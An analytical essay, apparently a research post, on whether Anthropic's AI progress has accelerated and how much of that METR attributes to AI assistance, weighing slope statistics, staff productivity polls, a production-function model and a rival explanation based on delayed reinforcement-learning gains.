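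A slope ratio describes the past year, and METR used other evidence to judge the next one. It saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would stop progress within 12 months, and it concluded that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But it was not confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

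The scores contain very little evidence on whether the slope is still rising, and even a rapid rise would be hard to distinguish from a steady new rate. Suppose Anthropic's record since the break is six models spread evenly over a year, with noise of 1.2 points, roughly the scatter of reasoning models on the public ECI. A quadratic fitted to those six points would have 80% power to detect continued acceleration only if the slope rose by about 40 points per year between the start and end of that year. The current slope is only about 26 points per year, if it is 1.9 times the 13.6 in Anthropic's earlier fit.

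Forecasts of much faster progress therefore need assumptions from outside the AECI. Thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also cites Benjamin Todd's projection, based on Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does, that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. Both extend recent trends beyond the observed data. According to METR's interviews, AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggest it could soon.

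### Whether AI caused the acceleration

METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, a simple 80/20 split of the increase means AI added 0.8 times the earlier pace and everything else added 0.2, so progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before. If the pace is only 1.3 times what it was, AI added 0.24 times the earlier pace.

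METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Steady growth in compute adds the same amount to progress each year, so compute could have steepened the trend only if its growth rate had increased. This is the best-supported of METR's causal claims because METR had Anthropic's internal compute figures. Other rival explanations remain, such as better training methods or more experiments. Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, so METR could not verify that division.

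Staff reports are much weaker evidence. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. Code output has a similar problem. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

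A common model of production shows how large personal gains can shrink. If research also depends on inputs that AI does not speed up, such as compute for experiments, then

research output = (staff productivity)^*a* × (other inputs)^(1 − *a*)

where *a*, between 0 and 1, measures how much output depends on staff. With the other inputs unchanged, a 12-fold gain in productivity doubles output if *a* is 0.28 and raises it 3.5 times if *a* is 0.5. The polls are therefore consistent with METR's doubling, but they would be consistent with many other rates too, even if every answer were accurate.

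METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since. A single ratio for the whole year averages over this change, which makes attribution harder. The pace in October 2026 must be higher than the year's average unless the contribution from other causes shrank as AI's grew.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) proposes an explanation for Anthropic's acceleration that doesn't require a speed-up from AI assistance. The rough doubling of the public ECI's slope in 2024 was mainly due to an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. The two companies' accelerations were similar in size, and Anthropic's may be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI coding assistants,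 which were not yet good enough.

This account fits METR's finding on compute, because a change in training method can raise the slope without faster growth in total compute. It also fits METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025. It fits less well with the claim that AI's contribution has kept growing, though that claim rests largely on interviews and redacted data. According to nostalgebraist, the break is visible in Anthropic's public ECI scores, but thezvi thinks that public models alone could show just a jump. There have been too few releases since late 2025 to rule out either reading.

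If the acceleration came from a delayed gain from reinforcement learning, the slope should change once and growth should then be steady, as apparently happened at OpenAI. If AI is increasingly speeding up the research that improves it, the slope should keep rising. Measurements of separate stages of training could distinguish these explanations sooner than the AECI can, because AI assistance should speed up work on pre-training as well as on reinforcement learning. METR had access to metrics on both, but its public report gives no acceleration or attribution figures for individual stages.
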